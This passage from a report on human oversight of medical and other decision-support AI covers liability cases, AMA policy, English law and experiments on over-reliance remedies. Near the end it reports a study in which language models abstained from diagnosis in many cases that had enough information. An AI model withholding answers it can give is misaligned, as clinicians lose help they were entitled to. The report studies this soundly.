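share of wrong outputs she overrides / share of correct outputs she overrides > (1 − e) / e.

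To improve on the accuracy of a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, the person who makes the decision must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. For a tool that is right 98 per cent of the time, she must be more than 49 times as likely to do so, so a better tool is harder to improve on. Her involvement may still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are much more harmful than the ones she introduces, and Article 14 is about reducing risks rather than maximising accuracy.

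Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches, both will confirm only 4 per cent, provided their errors are independent. However, they will probably make many of the same mistakes if they look at the same blurred photograph and know that the system has found a match. The requirement does not apply to police, border and asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

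### Checking whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* discusses methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether oversight is effective. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a hospital had trained its staff and that the software had an override button, but not that staff override the right outputs.

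Inspectors could test this by mixing known errors into a set of cases and recording what the overseers did. They would also have to count the correct outputs that overseers rejected, because an overseer who rejected every output would catch every error.

Such a test would need many cases. If an overseer caught 16 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 per cent. Inspectors would need about 250 errors to estimate a rate of 80 per cent to within 5 points. At a hospital whose tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a radiologist would have to review about 12,500 ordinary cases to see 250 errors. Planting errors more often would make the test quicker, but staff who saw an error in every fifth case would probably be more alert than on a normal day. Testing a whole department is therefore more practical than testing each person, though the result may still overstate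 how many errors staff normally catch.

### The Alabama screening case

American courts have already decided what a developer owes a patient when a doctor makes the final decision. The best-known case concerns Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a congenital heart defect. In August 2015 he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, for a heart check. The clinic used a screening programme from HeartWise, a Texas company. Staff ran a series of tests and sent the results to HeartWise, whose software marked each one normal or abnormal.

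Sampson's report described his heart ultrasound as within the normal range. It also listed the clinic's own reading of his electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner in effect told him he was healthy. Sampson died 17 days later of a congenital heart condition, and his widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors.

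Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writes that the developer, HeartWise, escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. However, the Supreme Court of Alabama's main opinion, in FindLaw's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, upheld the ruling for HeartWise on negligence but reversed the one on fraud, and sent the case back to the lower court.

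The licence was only one reason the negligence claim failed. The licence gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court held that the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans and referring patients to specialists. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's rules, but the widow had not alleged that it failed at either and had no evidence that it did. Her complaint was about medical care, which Alabama law treats separately, and both sides agreed that HeartWise was not a healthcare provider.

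The court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. Its reasoning suggests that a developer could be liable for inaccurate software even if the software's licence leaves the final decision to a doctor.

The fraud claim survived because of HeartWise's advertising. The company claimed in a brochure that its assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for several conditions, including heart disease. Sampson's mother testified that the family had probably looked at the company's website together before going. The court decided that a jury could find that Sampson relied on the advertising, but did not decide whether HeartWise's claims were false or had caused his death. As in the Benavides case against Tesla, a company that leaves the decision to the user may still be liable for encouraging the user to rely on its product.

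The court also revived the negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors, though only because they had never asked the lower court to dismiss it. It did not decide whether they had been careless.

The widow's own cardiology expert blamed the clinic, not HeartWise. He testified that the programme was meant for people in their fifties and looked for diseases that hardly ever occur at 29, Sampson's age. A normal result was therefore weak evidence that Sampson's heart was healthy, however accurate each test was. Under the licence, it was up to the clinic to notice that the programme was unsuitable for him.

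That division of responsibility was reasonable here because the clinic had examined Sampson and held ultrasound images that HeartWise never received. It would be harder to defend if a doctor could not see the information behind the tool's output. The case is also a limited guide to modern AI, because the court describes software that compared test results with fixed protocols.

### What American doctors and hospitals want

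The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organisation in the United States, argues that doctors often cannot check an AI tool. In its example, reported by Bettelheim, a system bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A doctor who cannot see those inputs may be unable to discover the mistake.

In October 2026 the AMA published guidance on AI agents that perform clinical functions. The guidance, which is not binding, would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). Later that month the AMA set out how physicians, developers and health systems should share liability. It also opposed vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical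 AI harms patients*), under which a customer agrees to cover the vendor's legal losses. A hospital that has signed such a clause may end up paying even if the law makes the vendor liable.

The AMA's House of Delegates adopted a firmer policy on 9 November. As Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* describe it, the association will campaign for laws under which:

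- physicians are not liable when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended
- physicians are not liable for declining to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation
- vendors, manufacturers or distributors are liable for defective products, and AI companies must carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance
- hospitals, insurers and others that require the use of a particular product are responsible for the harmful errors that result.

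If the law protected doctors from liability only when they followed the tool's advice, or only when they rejected it, it would push them towards the protected choice. Protecting both choices is better, but it removes one reason to check the advice. Students in Skitka's study made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy, though accountability had no such effect on pilots. Doctors would still care about their patients and their reputations, so nobody can say how much less they would check.

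If the protection for rejecting advice had no exceptions, a patient could not sue a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without looking at it. A narrower law could apply a form of process accountability, protecting only doctors who had examined the case and had a reason to disagree.

The policy also depends on what "as intended" and "defective" mean. The vendor usually writes the instructions. If the instructions require doctors to verify every output, a doctor who missed an error may not have used the tool as intended, in which case the policy would not protect her. A tool can also make mistakes without being defective. If a vendor truthfully advertises 90 per cent sensitivity, the tool will miss one sick patient in ten even when it works as described. A law would have to specify who, if anyone, compensates those patients.

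Nashville Medical News also reports an older AMA position that whoever requires the use of a tool should be responsible for its errors. This is sensible, because staff cannot avoid a product that their hospital orders them to use. But staff can feel pressure to use a tool without an order. In the Scandinavian hospital that van Voorst describes, they came to feel that they had to justify working without AI because patients would wait longer. A hospital could avoid formal responsibility by making a tool optional and then giving doctors too little time to work without it.

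Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in opaque software. That is partly fair, but a hospital can more easily notice when a tool performs badly on its patients than a distant vendor can. Wong and colleagues' results for the Epic sepsis model varied a good deal between hospitals, so both parties probably need to monitor performance.

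AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes extra monitoring after sale that ignores a product's risk. The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but it oversees only software that counts as a medical device, so even a strict framework would not cover some of the AI in hospitals.

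Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* proposes a compromise in which all three parties share liability. Developers would be responsible for their design and performance claims, and hospitals for testing tools locally and training staff. Clinicians would be responsible for using a tool appropriately, checking its output in proportion to the risk, and documenting when they relied on it or overrode it. This fits the facts of the Alabama case better than making one party responsible for everything. But it assumes that clinicians can verify an output, and a doctor who sees only a risk score may be unable to.

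### Doctors' liability in England

Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that supports doctors and other health professionals, made a similar case for reform in 2026. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes its warning that doctors could become a "liability sink", the obvious target for a damages claim. A doctor may be accused of negligence for rejecting appropriate AI advice if the patient does badly, or for following inappropriate advice.

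Medical Protection is right that doctors can face claims whether they follow or reject an AI's advice, but a claim does not establish negligence. A doctor who rejects good advice for a sound reason may have acted reasonably. In the American and German experiments that Tacconelli and colleagues describe, most groups on average rated the doctor's decision as reasonable whether or not she had followed the AI.

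The organisation also points to a gap in product liability. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, an injured person can claim against the producer of a defective product without proving carelessness. But courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. A patient injured by a faulty AI tool may therefore find it easier to sue the doctor than the developer. Phillips notes that the law is not entirely settled and that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, plans to review the subject. European legislators are already extending product liability to AI.

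The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed the gap in a consultation draft earlier in 2026. According to Phillips, it thought that AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, would come under the product rules, but stand-alone AI generally would not. Two patients could then have different rights because the same program was part of a scanner in one hospital and ran on an ordinary computer in another, which is hard to justify from a patient's point of view.

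The Taskforce stressed that negligence law is flexible. A court can ask who owed the patient a duty of care, what standard they had to meet, and whether their failure caused the harm. It could blame a hospital that bought a tool without testing it, a manufacturer that exaggerated its accuracy, or both. Phillips argues that somebody in the hospital's procurement team surely owes patients and doctors a duty to assess and monitor the tool, since a doctor may not have the time or knowledge to do so.

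The drawback is that English courts have not yet decided enough cases on medical AI for doctors, hospitals and manufacturers to know what standard they must meet. Strict liability for developers would make some claims easier, but a patient would still have to prove that a defect in the software caused the injury. She could also recover nothing if the developer were insolvent or based abroad, so the AMA's demand for compulsory insurance matters to patients as well as doctors.

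Professional bodies could reduce this uncertainty without waiting for Parliament, because courts consider their guidance when deciding what a reasonable doctor would do. A medical college could specify, for example, that a radiologist should look at every area a tool marks but need not investigate how the software works. She would then know what to check and could cite the guidance if someone questioned her decision. The guidance would protect patients only if the college had tested whether radiologists can follow it in the time they have.

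## What brings reliance closer to a tool's actual performance?

Most remedies for over-reliance and under-reliance change how often people follow a tool. Fewer help people distinguish its right advice from its wrong advice, which is harder and usually more useful. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a warning makes an operator reject a tenth of its advice at random. On average, she rejects two wrong recommendations, but also eight right ones. To judge a remedy, researchers therefore have to measure separately how it changes reliance on right advice and on wrong advice.

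### Explanations

Designers add explanations so that operators can check a tool's reasoning and reject advice that rests on a mistake. Early studies found that people did better with explained recommendations than they did alone, but this does not by itself show that the explanations helped them catch mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in the earlier studies they list, the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that makes people follow such a tool more often will raise their score, even if they learn nothing from the explanation.

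Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for an answer.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and the AI scored 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve scores on any of the three tasks, even when an expert wrote them. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, without making them better at telling which answers were right.

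The team also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with those recommendations less often, but their accuracy did not improve. When they doubted a recommendation, they still had to find the right answer themselves.

Explanations may work better when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

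Language models can now write out their reasoning in full. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans. A control group of 24 worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | List of five possible diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
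|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases GPT-4 got right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the control group | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Agreed with GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Agreed with GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(For the list, the figures refer to GPT-4's first choice. The ranges cover cases with sound and faulty explanations.)

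Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. Their conclusion holds when the reasoning is compared with the list, which may have discouraged radiologists from considering anything not on it. But radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation.

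GPT-4 was also right in one more case out of 20 when it wrote out its reasoning. That could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points by which the reasoning group beat the group with little or no explanation. Reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that allowed for GPT-4's correctness. However, format made no significant difference in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. Radiologists scored 94 per cent with the reasoning, 96 per cent with the list and 90 per cent with little or no explanation. The researchers reply that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support mattered most. The experiment is therefore good evidence that format affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that reasoning helps radiologists tell right output from wrong.

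### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes the operator think before accepting advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer before seeing them.

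| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. Judging from the published averages, people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the gain in accuracy when it was wrong.

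Participants probably did get somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They followed wrong suggestions much less often and mostly gave the right answer instead, while their accuracy fell only slightly when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, they still did far worse than people who had no AI. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement ingredient, the share who followed wrong suggestions fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, which was not significant.

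Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which AI recommendations biased judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing methods failed to reduce that bias. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing may have increased automation bias.

The simplest kind of forcing is to ask people to judge before they see the tool's output, but many public bodies do the opposite. In Catalonia, prison officials see a prisoner's risk rating from the RisCanvi system and then confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that officials disagree with the system 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. This does not prove over-reliance, since most ratings may be low and correct. But because officials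 do not record their own judgement first, the prison service has little evidence that they made one.

In two experiments, Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants from witness testimony with help from a supposed AI system. People were less accurate when the AI's assessment was wrong, particularly if they saw it before judging. Part of this effect of timing is inevitable, because the AI cannot influence a judgement someone has already given. It matters more whether people keep a correct judgement after the AI contradicts it.

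The evidence is mixed on whether it helps for people to judge a case before seeing the AI's advice. The veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022) agreed with the AI less when they judged first, including when it was wrong, but they also found it less useful and asked for fewer second opinions when they disagreed with it. Spillner and colleagues' online experiment suggested the opposite. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3 points higher than those who saw it second, but the difference was not significant. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses, but suggestions made after the doctors had formed a view barely helped.

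Judging first therefore does not suit every tool. If it makes experts less willing to change their minds, they will reject more wrong advice but also more correct advice, which does more harm than good when the tool is much better than they are. A hospital might still choose it because mock jurors blamed a radiologist less when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

A doctor who tells a language model her own diagnosis may change the advice she gets. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) is about this effect. To get an independent opinion, the doctor should write down her diagnosis but not show it to the model until it has answered.

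### Adapting advice to the user's trust

Lowering everyone's reliance harms people who already trust a good tool too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore varied an AI assistant's advice according to each user's trust in it. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw the assistant's advice and confidence, and could revise their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

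Doctors who disagreed with the assistant accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent when it was higher. Across the tasks, trust and switching correlated at about 0.8 to 0.95. These figures cannot be compared with the 0.25 in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, because Srinivasan and Thomason correlated averages for each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between people and cases.

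If a user's trust was 4 or lower, the assistant gave reasons for its answer (a supporting explanation). If trust was above 8, the assistant gave reasons its answer might be wrong (a counter-explanation). The researchers tested each method separately and then both together.

They added the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice that people accepted, and called the total inappropriate reliance. As with Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios, switching to the advice at random gives a total of about 100 per cent, so a lower total means that people were better at telling right advice from wrong.

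Showing supporting explanations when trust was low reduced this sum by 9 to 38 per cent, and showing counter-explanations when trust was high reduced it by 19 to 36 per cent. Accuracy rose by 10 to 19 per cent in the low-trust cases and by 8 to 20 per cent in the high-trust cases. Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

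These are among the clearest gains in discrimination from any remedy, but the experiments were small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople per group. The main experiments used a simulated assistant, and a computer decided at random whether each answer would be right. One further test, with 60 laypeople, used a real language model. In cases of low or high trust, total inappropriate reliance was 68 per cent with adapted advice and 84 per cent without it. The researchers could not recruit enough doctors for the same test.

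Some of the benefit may also come from waiting, because users who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. In a separate experiment with laypeople, a 10-second pause when their trust was high reduced over-reliance without any explanation. Telling distrustful users that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

A hospital would struggle to copy this method. The assistant needs to know how much the user trusts it, but few doctors would rate their trust after every patient, and the researchers' attempts to infer trust from users' behaviour worked poorly. The doctors in the experiment also learned immediately whether they had been right. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust is not a mistake if the tool is much better than its user.

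Another objection concerns accountability. A doctor who may have to defend her decision needs to know the reasons against it, whatever her trust score. If the software shows her those reasons only when her trust is high, she could be unprepared for a colleague's question.

### Letting the tool abstain

A tool can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. It answers only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains, or defers, leaving the decision to the operator. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which the tool answers fewer cases but makes fewer errors on the ones it answers.

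Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 cases, with 95 per cent confidence in 800 and 60 per cent in the other 200. If its confidence matches how often it is right, it gets 880 cases right, an error rate of 12 per cent. If it abstains from the 200 doubtful cases, its error rate on the rest is 5 per cent. An operator who follows it on those 800 and gets 75 per cent of the doubtful cases right will get 910 right in total.

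Suppose the tool is badly calibrated and reports 95 per cent confidence in half of the doubtful cases too. It answers 900 cases with an error rate of about 9 per cent, and the total falls to 895. The operator also sees 100 doubtful answers that look as reliable as the others. The hospital could raise the threshold to correct for confidence that was ten points too high in every case, but that won't work when the tool is overconfident only in certain cases that nobody can identify.

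The calculation assumes that an operator decides the withheld cases as well as she would without the tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians. They read about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. The clinicians decided which treatments to give, first alone and then with an AI system that scored each disease separately. About half saw all the system's predictions. For the others, the system withheld its wrong predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

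| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated although the patient did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Did not treat although the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

(The table covers only the diseases for which the system had a prediction to withhold. About 11 per cent of the withheld predictions were in fact right.)

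Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. That interpretation would be correct for an ordinary alarm, whose silence means that the tool found nothing. The clinicians may also have focused on the diseases that had a visible prediction.

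This kind of abstention therefore reduced one harm of wrong advice but not the other, which the researchers think may be more serious for these patients. Even this result is optimistic, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, whereas a working tool would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

Language models do not reliably make that estimate well. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), researchers gave models psychiatric cases and told them they could abstain. Most models still made a diagnosis in over 60 per cent of the cases that experts considered to have too little information. Models that abstained more often in these cases also tended to abstain when there was enough information, as Mistral-3.1-24B did in nearly 60 per cent of cases with enough information. Permission to abstain therefore shifted the models' threshold for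 diagnosing more than it improved their judgement. Larger or newer models may do better, but *Decide, Ask, or Defer* cites research showing that high diagnostic accuracy does not guarantee good decisions about when to abstain.

A less drastic option is to show operators the tool's confidence and leave the choice to them. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, this was enough for people using the AI to do better than either people or the AI alone. In Behzad and colleagues' income experiment, confidence scores and information on similar past cases both helped, except when the tool was wrong but had a high confidence score.

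### Training and feedback

Operators may learn when to reject a tool's advice by seeing it make mistakes. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, most of the AI's errors on book reviews were easy to recognise. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised people's accuracy by 5 per cent on this task but lowered it on the other two. The researchers suggest that people who had seen obvious errors became more careful.

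Experience with similar tools might also prevent operators from misreading an abstention. When the system in Jabbour and colleagues' study withheld predictions, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference. The researchers think formal training could help but did not try it.

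Feedback has stronger support. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 recent works, describes research in which feedback brought people's confidence in their own answers closer to their actual accuracy. They rejected correct advice less often and became more accurate than either people or the AI alone. This is good evidence that they got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, because following a tool at random cannot beat the better of the person and the tool. It also fits Lee's finding that operators weigh their trust in a tool against their self-confidence, since correcting their opinion of the tool corrects only one side of that comparison.

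Feedback is harder to provide in a hospital, where a diagnosis may take weeks to confirm and some patients never return. Clinicians can also draw the wrong conclusions from outcomes, as the doctors did in Vinas and colleagues' experiment with a meaningless AI label. Regularly sending each clinician a comparison of her decisions, the tool's advice and the final diagnoses would work better than relying on her memory of individual patients.

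Training that only warns people about bias is less promising. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of clinical decisions in which forcing people to think as they decided improved diagnoses more than teaching them about common errors beforehand. Teaching people to recognise specific failures, as DeGuzman did with drivers, may be more useful.

### Testing a tool locally before staff rely on it

Before launch, a hospital can run a tool silently, as Dutta and colleagues did with Epic's sepsis model, and compare its outputs with later diagnoses. The hospital learns how precise the alarms are on its own wards and can adjust the threshold.

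Estimating a tool's precision takes a manageable number of patients if the tool raises many alarms. A hospital needs about 200 alarms to estimate a precision of 16 per cent to within 5 percentage points. The tool in the earlier worked example, on the ward with a base rate of 2 per cent, would raise that many alarms in about 1,700 patients. Estimating its sensitivity as closely would take longer, because only 34 of those patients would have the disease.

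A silent trial measures the tool's performance but not how staff respond to it. To measure their response, a hospital could next show the advice in a random half of cases and record but hide it in the rest, as Cusacovich and colleagues did in simulated consultations. Such a trial is ethical only while the hospital does not know whether the tool helps, and staff must always be able to see urgent warnings that have already proved reliable.

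The hospital should repeat the silent trial after a major update. Samu and colleagues describe long-term logistics research in which inconsistent behaviour and frequent updates weakened users' trust even though the system still performed acceptably. That reaction is partly sensible, because what users had learned about the old version's mistakes might no longer apply.

### What do the remedies cost?

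Almost all of these remedies take time. Suppose a radiologist has to wait 30 seconds before seeing each recommendation, and this leads her to reject an extra 16 in every 100 wrong ones, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. If the tool is wrong in a quarter of cases, she avoids one more error for every 25 cases, after waiting a total of about 12 minutes. If it is wrong in one case in 50, she avoids one more for every 313 cases, after waiting more than two and a half hours. The more accurate the tool, the more waiting it takes to avoid each error, and this estimate ignores any correct recommendations she also rejects.

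Requiring a wait for every case is therefore hard to justify with a very accurate tool, unless its errors are extremely harmful. The hospital could require extra checking only where the tool's confidence is low or a mistake would be serious, much as driver-monitoring systems interrupt only drivers who seem inattentive. This would save time but miss the tool's confident errors.

Samu and colleagues report that prompting people to reflect through questions or feedback often reduced their performance and trust because it demanded more mental effort. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment found the forced designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI more and liked using it more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chooses between designs by asking staff which they prefer may therefore choose one that leads to more over-reliance.

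### Should a person and a tool share the task at all?

If a tool is more accurate alone than with a person, the hospital might do better to automate the task than to improve the person's reliance. The studies that Bansal and colleagues reviewed support this argument, and in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. But Bansal and colleagues also found that a person and an AI together could do better than either could alone when the two were about equally good. They add that even a much weaker partner can be useful if it makes different mistakes from the stronger one.

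Buçinca and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of how accurate a tool must be before it helps. When people saw advice immediately, right advice raised their accuracy by about 32 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 41. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate tool, it would help only if it was right more than 41 / (41 + 32), or 56 per cent, of the time. With forced reflection, the gain was about 27 points and the loss about 22, which lowers the threshold to 45 per cent. Forced reflection therefore matters most for mediocre tools, because a tool that is right between 45 and 56 per cent of the time would help only with it. People would do better without a tool that is right less than 45 per cent of the time.

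Neither calculation is enough for a hospital to decide whether to automate a task. A model's lead over radiologists on 20 published cases may shrink in practice, and someone must still be accountable for the result. Full automation also removes the people who might notice that a tool has become less accurate, so the hospital would still need clinicians to read a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's answers.
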